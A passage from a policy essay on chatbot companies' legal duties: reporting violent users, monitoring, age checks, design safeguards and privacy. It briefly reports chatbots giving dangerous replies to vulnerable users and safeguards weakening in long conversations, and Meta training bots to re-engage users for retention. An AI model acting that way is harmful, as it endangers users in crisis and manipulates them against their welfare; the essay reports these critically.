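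The best reply is that the same model predicts too little reporting when liability is weak. Suppose the company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of having to pay $20 million. Its expected liability is then $20,000, so it reports only people whose chance of violence is above 1 in 100 and misses many who should be reported. OpenAI's silence in June 2025, when no court had recognised a duty to report, fits this version better than the first. Reporting can also embarrass the company and lose it customers, which makes it even less likely to report.

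In the first example, a legislature could in principle bring the company's threshold close to the right one by capping its expected liability at about $385,000, or by making it pay $5,000 to each harmless person it reports. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators?* uses this kind of analysis to compare how platforms respond to different liability rules, and it recommends a duty of care combined with procedural reforms. But nobody knows the true values needed to set such amounts. American law also does little to make companies pay for mistaken reports. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a harmless person whom a provider reports in good faith as an emergency will usually have no claim under it.

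### What a company ought to have known

The model starts with someone the software has already flagged. Before that, the company has to decide whether to search at all, which depends on whether the legal standard is what it knew or what it should have known.

| Legal standard | If the company searches | If it does not search |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Liable if it found the dangerous user and did too little | Not liable |
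| "Should have known" | Liable if it did too little, or if its search was unreasonably poor | Liable if a reasonable search would have found the user |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100 million users, ten of whom will attack someone, and that scanning everyone costs $10 million. Under a "should have known" standard, a company that doesn't scan is liable for $100 million, so scanning saves money even if it catches only two of the ten. Under an actual knowledge standard, a company that doesn't scan owes nothing. Scanning would cost it $10 million and give it knowledge that people can sue it over.

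A 1995 New York ruling showed how the law can expose an online service to more liability if it moderates its users' posts. An anonymous user had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of Prodigy's bulletin boards, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. Four years earlier, in *Cubby v. CompuServe*, a federal court had treated a rival service like a bookshop, which is liable for a libel only if it knew or had reason to know of it. But Prodigy advertised itself as family-friendly, used software to screen out offensive words and had volunteers enforce its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, the judge held that this made it a publisher, which is responsible for what it prints whether or not it noticed the libel.

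Congress passed Section 230 the following year largely to undo this ruling. A modern actual-knowledge rule would be milder because it would hold a company liable only for what it saw, but monitoring would still create legal risk.

Critics of these duties can therefore argue that either standard distorts what companies do. But privacy groups don't want companies to read users' conversations, so they have less reason to object to an actual knowledge standard than victims' families do.

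The EU has tried to separate the duty to report from the duty to monitor. According to the UK Parliament's *Regulating in a digital world*, the EU's e-Commerce Directive barred governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor but let them require companies to report illegal content once they were aware of it. The Digital Services Act keeps that ban and requires hosting services, which store what their users provide, to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A company does not lose its legal protection merely because it searches voluntarily. Whether a chatbot is a hosting service remains unsettled, but the Act shows that a legislature can require reporting without requiring a search.

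The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes something similar for American chatbots. Companies would have to publish and follow a policy on violent users, and have people review each case before referring credible, specific and imminent threats to the authorities. They would have no general duty to monitor users, which answers the argument about searching fairly well. A company could still avoid reports by monitoring less, but most large providers have their own reasons to monitor.

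### Vague harms and large fines

A company that is unsure what the law requires, and faces a large fine for doing too little, will tend to do too much. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights group, attributes much of the trouble with the Online Safety Act to this tendency in its *Briefing* for a parliamentary debate in December 2025. The Act combines large fines with broad definitions of content harmful to children, and the group argues that platforms therefore put lawful material behind age checks. It says people are objecting to such checks on Bluesky, Spotify and Xbox services. Forums about alcohol, sex or drugs are easy to restrict, although teenagers may need the advice they find there. More than 550,000 people had signed a petition to repeal the Act.

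EFF makes the same prediction about the Kids Online Safety Act in the United States. It argues that if a platform can be sued over content that somebody later links to an eating disorder or drug use, the safest response is to close forums on those subjects, including those where people help each other recover. It also objects that elected state attorneys general would enforce the law and so would help decide what teenagers across the country may read.

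The drafting of chatbot bills raises similar problems. After criticism, members of Congress narrowed the GUARD Act to AI companions but raised the maximum penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation. Part of the new definition covers systems that engage with a user's "emotional disclosures". EFF argues that this could include a customer service bot that responds sympathetically to an angry customer, and that small developers may block younger users. Australia can fine companion chatbot companies up to A$825,000 a day if they don't answer the eSafety Commissioner's notices. AEI, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues in *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025) that the country is acting on anecdotes, with little evidence of harm there.

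Smith has found the same vagueness in the rules for detection software. Software that catches more of the target material usually produces more false positives. In 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms strike an "appropriate" balance between catching more and avoiding false positives, but Smith pointed out that it set no maximum for false positives and let companies decide how many flagged items people should review. Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. Smith concluded that users could not predict whether a platform would block a lawful post. A company that can be fined for missing target material, but not for false positives, has a reason to make its software more sensitive.

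These are good arguments about restricting speech but weaker ones about surveillance. A chatbot that refuses to discuss drugs is less useful, but it can refuse without anyone reading the conversation or keeping a file on the user. Most of the examples from Open Rights Group and EFF involve blocked content or age checks, so they don't show that companies will read more messages.

Lawmakers and regulators have also responded to some of the criticism. Ofcom dropped automatic fraud detection from its final code, and the Australian bill excluded certain harm reduction information. *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, which explains the proposal Smith criticised, argues that the duty concerns how a service is designed and run, and was meant to avoid the mistake of treating particular items of content as the problem.

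In Canada, Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will make chatbot companies monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. More monitoring is plausible because the bill requires chatbots to interrupt dangerous conversations. But a company can meet that requirement without telling the police anything, so reporting users does little to protect it from a fine, and the predicted rise in disclosures is doubtful.

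### The park owner and the bar

Smith's 2018 argument rests on the limits of ordinary duties of care. The owner of a theme park must keep the rides and paths safe, but has no duty to check what visitors say to each other. The English case closest to a duty to stop one customer from hurting another is *Everett v Comojo*, in which a guest at a members' bar stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty but had not breached it, because it had no reason to expect violence and did not have to search people for weapons at the door.

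The same case provides a reply to Smith. The judge suggested that a club with a history of guests bringing in weapons might have to search them. A duty can therefore grow with what the owner knows, and a company that has banned someone for planning violence more closely resembles that club. Smith also accepted that duties of care properly cover physical injury, and he objected mainly to extending them to distress and other harms caused by words. A narrow duty to respond to a planned shooting avoids much of that objection, but a duty to prevent emotional harm does not.

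His analogies also fit social media better than chatbots. He wrote that holding a platform responsible for its users' behaviour was like equating sparks from a locomotive with what the passengers say to each other. A chatbot's replies are more like the sparks, because they come from the company's own product. But what the user types is still like the passengers' conversation, and that is usually what would be reported.

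### Checking everyone to find the children

A company that must treat children differently has to identify them, which requires learning something about every user. EFF argues that the Kids Online Safety Act's duty of care therefore gives companies a reason to check ages, despite the disclaimers in the bill. The first version of the GUARD Act went further and, according to EFF, could have required age checks even for search engines that use AI.

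Supporters often compare online age checks with showing identification at a bar. EFF replies that a bouncer hands the card back, while an online service may keep a copy. Open Rights Group cites a leak at the messaging service Discord that exposed the identity photographs of up to 70,000 users. Many Americans also lack a current government document or an account at a major bank.

Some child safety bills would directly require monitoring. Under Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act, companies would have to offer parents a "family account" containing a full record of a teenager's conversations, with tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what the teenager wrote. They would also have to alert parents when a teenager tried to disable the controls. EFF objects that such an archive would attract hackers and people suing the family, and that an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old would get the same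 system. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit what companies do with a child's chat logs but let them collect data to identify and address "harm to users", a phrase EFF considers dangerously vague.

Parents have a stronger claim than companies or the police to know what a young child is doing, and the parents of a teenager could decline the family account. The parents of a child under 13 could not decline it, because the account would be the only way to give consent. EFF recommends giving everyone the same privacy protections so that companies don't need to ask anyone's age, but few adults would accept the limits on time or sexual content that apply to children. Checking age once on the device, as California plans to do, exposes less information to each company. Open Rights Group is willing to consider that approach but worries that it would give Apple and Google more power over the market.

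### What the police could not read without a warrant

American police can get a warrant for someone's private messages only by showing a judge why they suspect a crime. A provider can scan everyone's conversations without suspicion and give the police the worst of them. EFF argues that the Constitution requires police to "get a warrant" for chat logs. If legal pressure makes companies search and report more, the police may receive conversations they could not have obtained themselves, and the pressure may still be too indirect for a court to treat the company as the government's agent.

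The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026), a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that some proposed responses to Tumbler Ridge may violate the right to protection from unreasonable search. It adds that another bill, C-22, introduced in March 2026, would lower the threshold for police to obtain subscriber information from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "reasonable grounds to suspect".

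The usual reply is that a private company may report what it finds on its own computers, just as a hotel may report a weapon that a cleaner discovers. The comparison is fair when a company comes across a threat while doing something else, but it becomes less convincing as the law gives the company more reason to search for threats. A duty limited to what a company has already found, like the European one, mostly preserves the warrant requirement.

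The law professor Theodore Christakis also objects that nobody outside the companies can judge how well they decide whether to refer conversations to the police. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) writes that companies make these decisions "largely in private and at scale". The criteria, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden. He draws on Tumbler Ridge, the shooting at Florida State University, and an incident in Strasbourg that brought out armed police. He adds that lawyers in civil cases, hackers, and police with a court order can also get the stored conversations. With one kind of order, a reverse-prompt warrant, police ask a company to identify everyone who typed a particular prompt.

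Unlike a suspect, who can challenge a warrant in court, a user whom a company has reported may never learn why its software flagged them. This secrecy already exists under voluntary reporting, so it is also an argument for legislation. A statute could require companies to publish their criteria and their mistakes, and both Canada's bill and the NYU proposal go some way towards that. Christakis argues for refining the existing rules rather than abolishing referrals. Among other things, he recommends telling users, where feasible, when the company has escalated their conversation for human review.

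Another practical limit is how many reports the police can handle. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said that Canada could pass a reporting law but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

### Companies were already looking

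The strongest reply is that companies were watching their users before they had any duty to. Email providers have scanned for spam and known abuse images for many years, and payment companies look for fraud. Chatbot providers have their own reasons to look, such as keeping criminals off their services. In the first part of his study, Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this on screen. Reviewed chats could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them, and safety scores for up to seven. Every major provider also trained its models on consumer chats by default.

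Some free speech advocates think lawsuits are partly responsible for this monitoring. In an August 2025 post about mental health, OpenAI disclosed that it scans for users planning to hurt others and may refer them to the police. Ari Cohn of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, called this an "entirely predictable course correction" after lawsuits and a press campaign, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. But OpenAI's software had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter two months before the disclosure, and before Adam Raine's parents sued, so that lawsuit cannot explain why the scanning began.

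Existing monitoring weakens the claim that a legal duty would create surveillance from nothing, but a duty could still make surveillance worse. Matching a picture against a list of known images requires much less judgement than deciding whether an angry person means what they type. A company that scans voluntarily can also stop, or build a product whose contents it can't see, and a duty to search would remove both options.

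In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware designed to keep the company from reading them. Christakis calls it the first mass-market example of confidentiality that depends on design instead of a promise. It would be one of the legally safest products a company could offer under an actual knowledge standard, but a victim's lawyer could call it deliberate blindness under a "should have known" standard. Christakis acknowledges that a provider unable to see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm.

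## The case for regulating the product instead of watching the user

A company can decide in advance how its chatbot will behave, even if it cannot see users' conversations. It can train the model to refuse requests for suicide methods and leave out features that keep lonely teenagers talking late into the night. Some supporters of a duty of care think companies should meet it mainly through such design choices. They want companies to be legally responsible for foreseeable harm, but they want regulators to examine the product and look as little as possible at what individual users type.

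### A duty that concerns design

Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law at the University of Essex, helped devise the British duty of care. In November 2026 she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it makes sense to focus on a service's "choice architecture", meaning the ways its design steers people, because companies control it. Baroness Kidron, who founded the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, had earlier applied a similar idea to personal data when she led the campaign in Parliament for the Age Appropriate Design Code, a 2020 British data protection code. It requires online services that children are likely to use to collect as little data from children as possible, set privacy to high by default, and avoid nudging children into weaker settings.

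Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a design duty on chatbot companies, requiring them to test their products for harm to minors and publish the results. This would help companies show that they had taken reasonable care. The group does not trust voluntary promises, and says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Ruggeri (2025) weighs the strengths and limits of leaving the problem to lawsuits in *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*, and also argues that design safeguards are essential.

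How much a duty of care encourages monitoring depends on what counts as a breach. *Platform Duty of Care after the Supreme Court Ruling* (Hartmann, Costa and colleagues, 2025) reviews 58 works of Brazilian legal scholarship and finds two forms of the duty. Under a process-focused duty, a company must take defined precautions, and a regulator can penalise it for skipping them even if nobody gets hurt. Under an outcome-focused duty, the company is liable when a specified harm occurs, however hard it tried to prevent it. A company that is liable for every attack has a reason to monitor all its users, but if its duty is to make a chatbot that passes a test, it can comply by building one that does.

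In practice the two forms mix. Brazil's Supreme Court has imposed preventive duties on platforms and made them liable for damages if they neglect those duties and serious harm follows. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants families to have a clear way to sue. A company that expects to be sued may keep conversations to defend itself, even if its duty covers only design.

Several people who helped shape the British Act think Ofcom has done too little with it. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, told the Lords committee that Ofcom was wrong to say platforms have no duty to look for illegal content. Woods said Ofcom had concentrated on removing illegal content and checking ages, the two things the Act mentioned specifically. If she is right, legislators who want safer design will have to name specific design measures.

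### Safeguards inside the product

Testers can find faults in a chatbot before release without reading any real child's messages. They can pose as children in hundreds of scripted conversations, repeating each script because the model's replies vary, and count, for example, how often the chatbot gives a crisis line to a tester posing as a child who mentions self-harm. In October 2026 the American charity Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a compulsory risk assessment would probably have caught this before release.

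Britain already regulates some digital mental health products as medical devices, including those intended to diagnose or treat a condition, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). A general-purpose assistant can avoid those rules because its maker sells it for other purposes, though people may use it as a therapist. In March 2026 the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made companies assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it in the UK, with prison sentences of up to five years for breaches, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

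Other measures change the relationship between the chatbot and the user. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, distinguish these from "locks and blocks", their term for age gates and content filters. They found that Australia's code is strong on locks and blocks and on holding companies accountable, but could do more about harmful relationships. OpenAI's policies were the most advanced on relationships but had little outside accountability.

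A company can stop its chatbot from simulating romance with minors by giving their accounts a version of the model that declines romantic role-play and filtering its replies. This doesn't require anyone to read the child's messages. Teenagers may move to another app, though, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the popularity of companion apps that offer romantic or sexual role-play.

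The group also identifies memory of past conversations and human-like personalities as risky features for young people. California's new law turns off memory between conversations for children by default, which limits both the chatbot's influence over the child and the record the company keeps. But a chatbot without memory cannot take into account that the same child was suicidal the day before. Session limits are simpler because they only require tracking time, but a child can get around them by opening another app.

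Fraser and colleagues report that people usually know a companion chatbot is not a person and become attached to it anyway, so changing the chatbot's behaviour may achieve more than the regular reminders of this that some American laws require. Leaked documents showed that Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A law could ban such messages for everyone, and companies could comply without any information about their users.

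Software can check each message for signs of crisis and change the reply. The chatbot then refuses to give information about suicide methods, responds sympathetically and offers a crisis line, without storing the message or showing it to an employee. Fraser and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, far more than reviewers could handle individually.

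Researchers at Maastricht University, in *Virtual companions, real responsibility*, propose a separate "Good Samaritan AI" for chatbots that remember past conversations. It would look for signs of risk, warn the user about dangerous patterns and suggest sources of support. This is still monitoring and requires a stored history, but the warning goes to the user.

A company can also let users name a friend or relative for it to contact in an emergency. The alert need only ask that person to check on the user, without including any of the conversation. This could help a suicidal user who has somebody to turn to. It is much less likely to stop an attack, because a person planning one has little reason to name a contact.

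### Proving age without giving a name

A user can prove their age to a website without the website learning who they are, and without the organisation that checked their age learning which website they visited. One way to do this is a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s. It works like this:

1. The user shows a document once to an issuer, such as a bank or a government agency.
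2. The user's phone generates a long random number, which will become the proof of age, and disguises it before sending it to the issuer.
3. The issuer confirms that the user is over 18 and signs the disguised number without being able to see the original.
4. The phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The website checks the signature against the issuer's public key and admits the user.

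In Chaum's version, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The phone converts its random number into a value h, picks another random number r, and sends the issuer h × rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by n, and d is chosen so that (rᵉ)ᵈ = r, so the phone receives hᵈ × r. It divides by r to get the signature hᵈ. The website raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is h. Because r is random, the issuer learns nothing about h and cannot recognise the signature later, even if the website shows it to the issuer.

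The way proofs are issued and used also has to protect privacy. If a phone requests a proof just as the user opens a website, the issuer and the website could compare times and link the user to the visit, so the phone should collect several proofs in advance. Each proof should work only once, because websites could use a reused proof to track the user. The issuer must use the same key for everybody, since a separate key for each person would identify them. An adult can still give a proof to a child, and the anonymity makes this hard to detect.

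Software on the user's phone can also estimate age from a picture that never leaves the phone, and send the website only a yes or no. The website then has to trust a device that the user controls and might tamper with. When a check does send a picture or document to a company, as most document checks do, the main protection is prompt deletion, which Australia's minimum age rule and New York's new chatbot law both require.

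### Australia's trial of age checks

The Australian government commissioned a trial to find out whether these methods work. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) covers 48 providers. The researchers ran laboratory tests, interviewed providers, and studied their privacy policies and their own product descriptions. They also ran trials with about 1,250 to 1,300 participants at 11 schools in five states and territories, and sent mystery shoppers to try the products. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, reviewed and approved the trial plan.

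The report's main conclusion was that age checks can work "privately, efficiently and effectively" in Australia, and that no single method suits every purpose. The Australian Government called age assurance "practical and achievable" in *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*.

Age checks against documents and records were accurate, averaging 97.05% in mystery shopper tests. The 24 age verification providers underwent 11,934 tests. Eighteen providers returned only an answer such as "over 18", and at least 14 supported tokens or other ways of disclosing only part of a person's information. But several systems that keep a reusable proof in a digital wallet were still prototypes. Verification was also difficult for children, who often lack suitable records, and for people in remote communities.

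In the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), facial age estimation was much less reliable near the legal age. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. The report gives pooled results from six providers for a service that admits people aged 16 or over.

| True age | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% wrongly admitted |
| 13 | 38% wrongly admitted |
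| 14 | 59% wrongly admitted |
| 15 | 73% wrongly admitted |
| 16 | 14% wrongly refused |
| 17 | 9% wrongly refused |
| 18 | 2% wrongly refused |

These figures leave out two providers that performed consistently badly. The report's text also gives lower refusal rates for 16- and 17-year-olds, 8.5% and 2.6%, without explaining the difference. The software tended to overestimate the age of 14-year-olds, judging more than half of them to be 16 or older.

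A pass mark set above the legal age reduces these errors. According to the trial, a service that admitted only people estimated to be at least 19 or 20 would let through hardly any under-16s, but many 16- and 17-year-olds would need a second check. The report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect the software to enforce an exact age without either errors or a higher pass mark.

Critics accused the trial of presenting its results too favourably. John Pane, the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report and press release, according to the group's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*. The Guardian analysed the data and found that age estimation was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age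 assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, although the main report had concluded that the systems performed broadly consistently across groups.

The conclusion about privacy also needs caution, because the researchers wrote that they could not examine 48 providers closely enough to clear any of them under privacy law, and they relied heavily on the companies' own policies and statements. Even so, they found that a minority of verification providers were keeping selfies or copies of identity documents for all users, because the providers expected that regulators, the police or coroners might one day ask how a particular person had passed a check.

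*Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* gives the example of a coroner investigating the suicide of someone who had passed an age check. One company, FastAs, described a central database that would allow "later retrieval and policy compliance". Others kept less, such as session tokens or transaction records that did not name the user. A minority of facial estimation providers kept face images to check accuracy, or logged how close a person came to the pass mark. An image or an estimate of 17.9 years could later identify or embarrass someone.

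This is good evidence that companies can respond to legal uncertainty by collecting more data, even if nobody has asked for it, but it concerns age-check firms and does not show that chatbot providers do the same. The researchers asked for rules on what firms may keep, for how long, and who may see it. They also suggested that using an independently tested system should be a sufficient defence, even if the system made a mistake. A firm with that defence would not need to keep a child's selfie to protect itself. In *Preliminary Findings of the Australian Government’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*, Electronic Frontiers Australia warned of a "honeypot of personal and (potentially) biometrics data" and asked providers to certify that they had destroyed the data from the trial's test subjects.

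### Conversations the company cannot read or reveal

Sealed hardware, which Meta uses for its private AI mode on WhatsApp, can keep a chatbot's provider from reading conversations. The user's phone requests a signed statement of what software the server is running. The phone compares this with a list of approved software and, if they match, encrypts the message so that only a key inside the hardware can decrypt it. The model reads the message and writes its reply there, and the system then erases both. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the experts who inspect the software.

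A company that uses sealed hardware can run its safety classifier inside it, so that a suicidal user is shown a crisis line and nobody outside learns of it. The company cannot review the conversation or refer it to the police unless it builds in a way for messages to leave, which would weaken the privacy guarantee for every user. Unlogged chat is simpler: the company processes messages normally and deletes them afterwards. Users have to trust the company to delete them, and a court may order it to stop.

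Legal privilege would protect conversations that a company does keep. A privilege lets people withhold certain confidential communications from a court, such as those with a lawyer. Sam Altman has called for a similar protection for conversations with AI. Such a protection might have kept the 20 million ChatGPT logs out of the copyright case in New York, but it could also keep evidence from families suing a provider. It would not necessarily prevent emergency referrals. When the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), it noted that the privilege must sometimes give way to prevent serious harm.

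Unlike a privilege, which would limit what courts can demand, a fiduciary duty would limit what the company itself can do. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, must put another person's interests before their own in the matters entrusted to them. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that AI developers take on this role when they design a chatbot to seem attentive and invite users to rely on it, even if the terms of service deny this obligation. They would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties could cover a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months. The duty of loyalty would conflict with training a chatbot to keep people talking at the expense of their welfare. Lange also proposes monitoring harm in aggregate, which could mean looking for patterns across all users instead of building a file on each one.

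Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, puts more emphasis on confidentiality, which he compares to the protection for conversations with a lawyer. Under his proposal, a chatbot would ask users about their privacy preferences at the start, offer conversations that disappear, and encrypt what it kept. It would not pass information to others without permission except in "extraordinary circumstances", such as a criminal investigation. That exception could cover the referral of the Florida woman, so the protection would depend largely on who decides which circumstances are extraordinary.

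Law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection in 2019 to a similar proposal for social media companies. Directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who may profit from practices that harm users. A statute could put users first, but a company that depends on keeping people engaged would face constant pressure to interpret its duty to users narrowly.

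### Where design falls short

Many design measures do not require the company to know who is a child, or to keep any conversations.

| Measure | Needs the user's age? | Needs stored conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | No | No |
| No messages to draw users back | No | No |
| Crisis line inside the conversation | No | No |
| Session limits for minors | Yes | No |
| No simulated romance with minors | Yes | No |
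| "Good Samaritan AI" | No | Yes |

Many adults would reject the age-dependent measures for themselves, so companies that adopt them will still have to check ages. Anonymous proofs of age would make this much less intrusive, but they are not yet widely available. Until they are, a rule against chatbot romance with minors will in practice require many users to undergo a document check, a face scan or age prediction. Age prediction examines how people use the chatbot, which undermines the aim of regulating the product instead of watching the user.

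Safeguards inside the conversation can also fail. In its August 2025 post on mental health, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The model might correctly suggest a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer the safeguards should have prevented. This is a serious weakness because the people most attached to a chatbot tend to have the longest conversations. Testers can evaluate whole conversations instead of single messages, as in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, but it is hard to reproduce months of intimacy before release. Companies also change their models frequently, so one test before launch is not enough.

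Encryption makes it harder to prove what a chatbot company knew. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents rely partly on the company's 377 flags on their son's messages, which would not exist if OpenAI had been unable to see the conversations. The family could still have used any copy on his phone to show that the chatbot behaved dangerously. That might have been enough for a defective design claim, but probably not for a claim that the company knew of the danger and ignored it.

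Lange distinguishes such cases by motive. A company that chooses an architecture to protect privacy limits what the duty of care can require of it, while one that chooses an architecture to avoid knowing about harm is evading the duty. The distinction is fair but hard to apply, because a company can have both motives. A court would have to look at internal documents from the time of the decision and at whether the company had put working safeguards inside the encrypted conversation.

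The design approach does least for people a user might hurt. Fiduciary duties protect the user, and most of the other measures concern children's welfare. In the Tumbler Ridge case, better design might have prevented the replies that Mother Jones reported, but it would not have alerted the police to the shooter. A government that wants companies to report dangerous users has to let them see at least some conversations and decide how far to trust their judgement.

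## Whether legal pressure has increased monitoring

Legal pressure may have expanded the monitoring of chatbot users but did not create it, since OpenAI's software was already looking for violent users in June 2025. Since that summer, OpenAI has introduced age prediction and alerts to parents, loosened its criteria for telling the police about a user, and made more than 200 police referrals in a single quarter. Most of these changes followed a lawsuit, a death or a threat of legislation.

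If monitoring appears to increase after legal pressure, that is weak evidence that the pressure caused the increase. Companies tend to discuss their monitoring when journalists or politicians are asking about it, so an announcement may describe an existing practice. A company that gains users will also find more dangerous ones, even if it monitors each person no more closely.

### OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its scanning and police referrals on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post on mental health that free speech advocates criticised. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* connected the post to the suicide of a teenager whose parents partly blamed ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* noted recent press coverage of violence, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to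 publish more after its next major update but that recent cases had made it important to do so sooner, so pressure probably brought the disclosure forward.

OpenAI added that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Three weeks later it made an exception for children. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. He also announced age prediction for ChatGPT, which would treat users as under 18 when their age was in doubt. In some cases or countries the company might also ask for identity documents. Altman called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought it worthwhile.

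OpenAI was under pressure when Altman's post appeared. Five days earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Adam Raine's father and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day of the post.

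The alerts began that autumn, when OpenAI let parents link their accounts to a teenager's. Parents cannot read the conversations, but they may get an alert if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. A reviewer may therefore have read much of what the teenager wrote.

The next changes followed pressure from Canada. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February 2026 and left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. Two days later, OpenAI promised in its letter to set up a direct contact point with Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its software.

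The most important change in the letter apparently predated the killings. OpenAI wrote that "several months ago" it had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria for referrals. Under the new criteria, it could report someone who had not discussed a target, a method or a time. If the date is right, which nobody outside the company can check, Tumbler Ridge did not cause the loosening, although the Raine lawsuit and the bad publicity of August 2025 may have.

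OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a public notice dated 28 April, described the new criteria to users. It appeared four days after Altman's apology to Tumbler Ridge and did not mention the town, as Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out. By 30 April victims' families had filed lawsuits in California, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). The notice lists tools for detecting violence, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and fingerprint matching. Reviewers consider a flagged message alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI also wrote that some risks show only as a pattern across several conversations, which is a reason to keep and connect what a person writes over weeks or months.

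In May OpenAI added Trusted Contact, which lets adult users name someone for the company to notify if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. Reviewers check each case before sending a notification, which does not include the conversation. They aim to do this in under an hour.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Under-18s will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, also reported the limits for under-18s. Supporters of design duties want product changes of this kind, but the rule for teenagers works only if OpenAI predicts which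 users are teenagers.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI

Anthropic has published much less about its monitoring for violence. Since at least October 2025, four months before Tumbler Ridge, its consumer terms have reserved the right to report users to the police "at our sole discretion". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* describes one of its two known referrals, in San Francisco, which involved an alleged threat against Anthropic's own chief executive. Almost any company would report such a threat whatever the law required. Self-interest is a less obvious explanation for the Florida referral. By then dozens of plaintiffs were suing OpenAI for not alerting the police, and Anthropic's lawyers almost certainly knew this, but the company has not given its reasons for the referral.

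Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude. In December 2025, before most of the American laws on chatbots and age took effect, it wrote that its software flags users who mention being under 18 so that staff can review and close their accounts. It also said it was developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is a minor. Enforcing the age limit this way means examining adults' conversations for those signs too.

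Meta announced alerts for parents on 16 July 2026, ten months after the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into it began. It built software to flag chats in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves, and staff review each one before sending an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta will "err on the side of caution and alert the parent".

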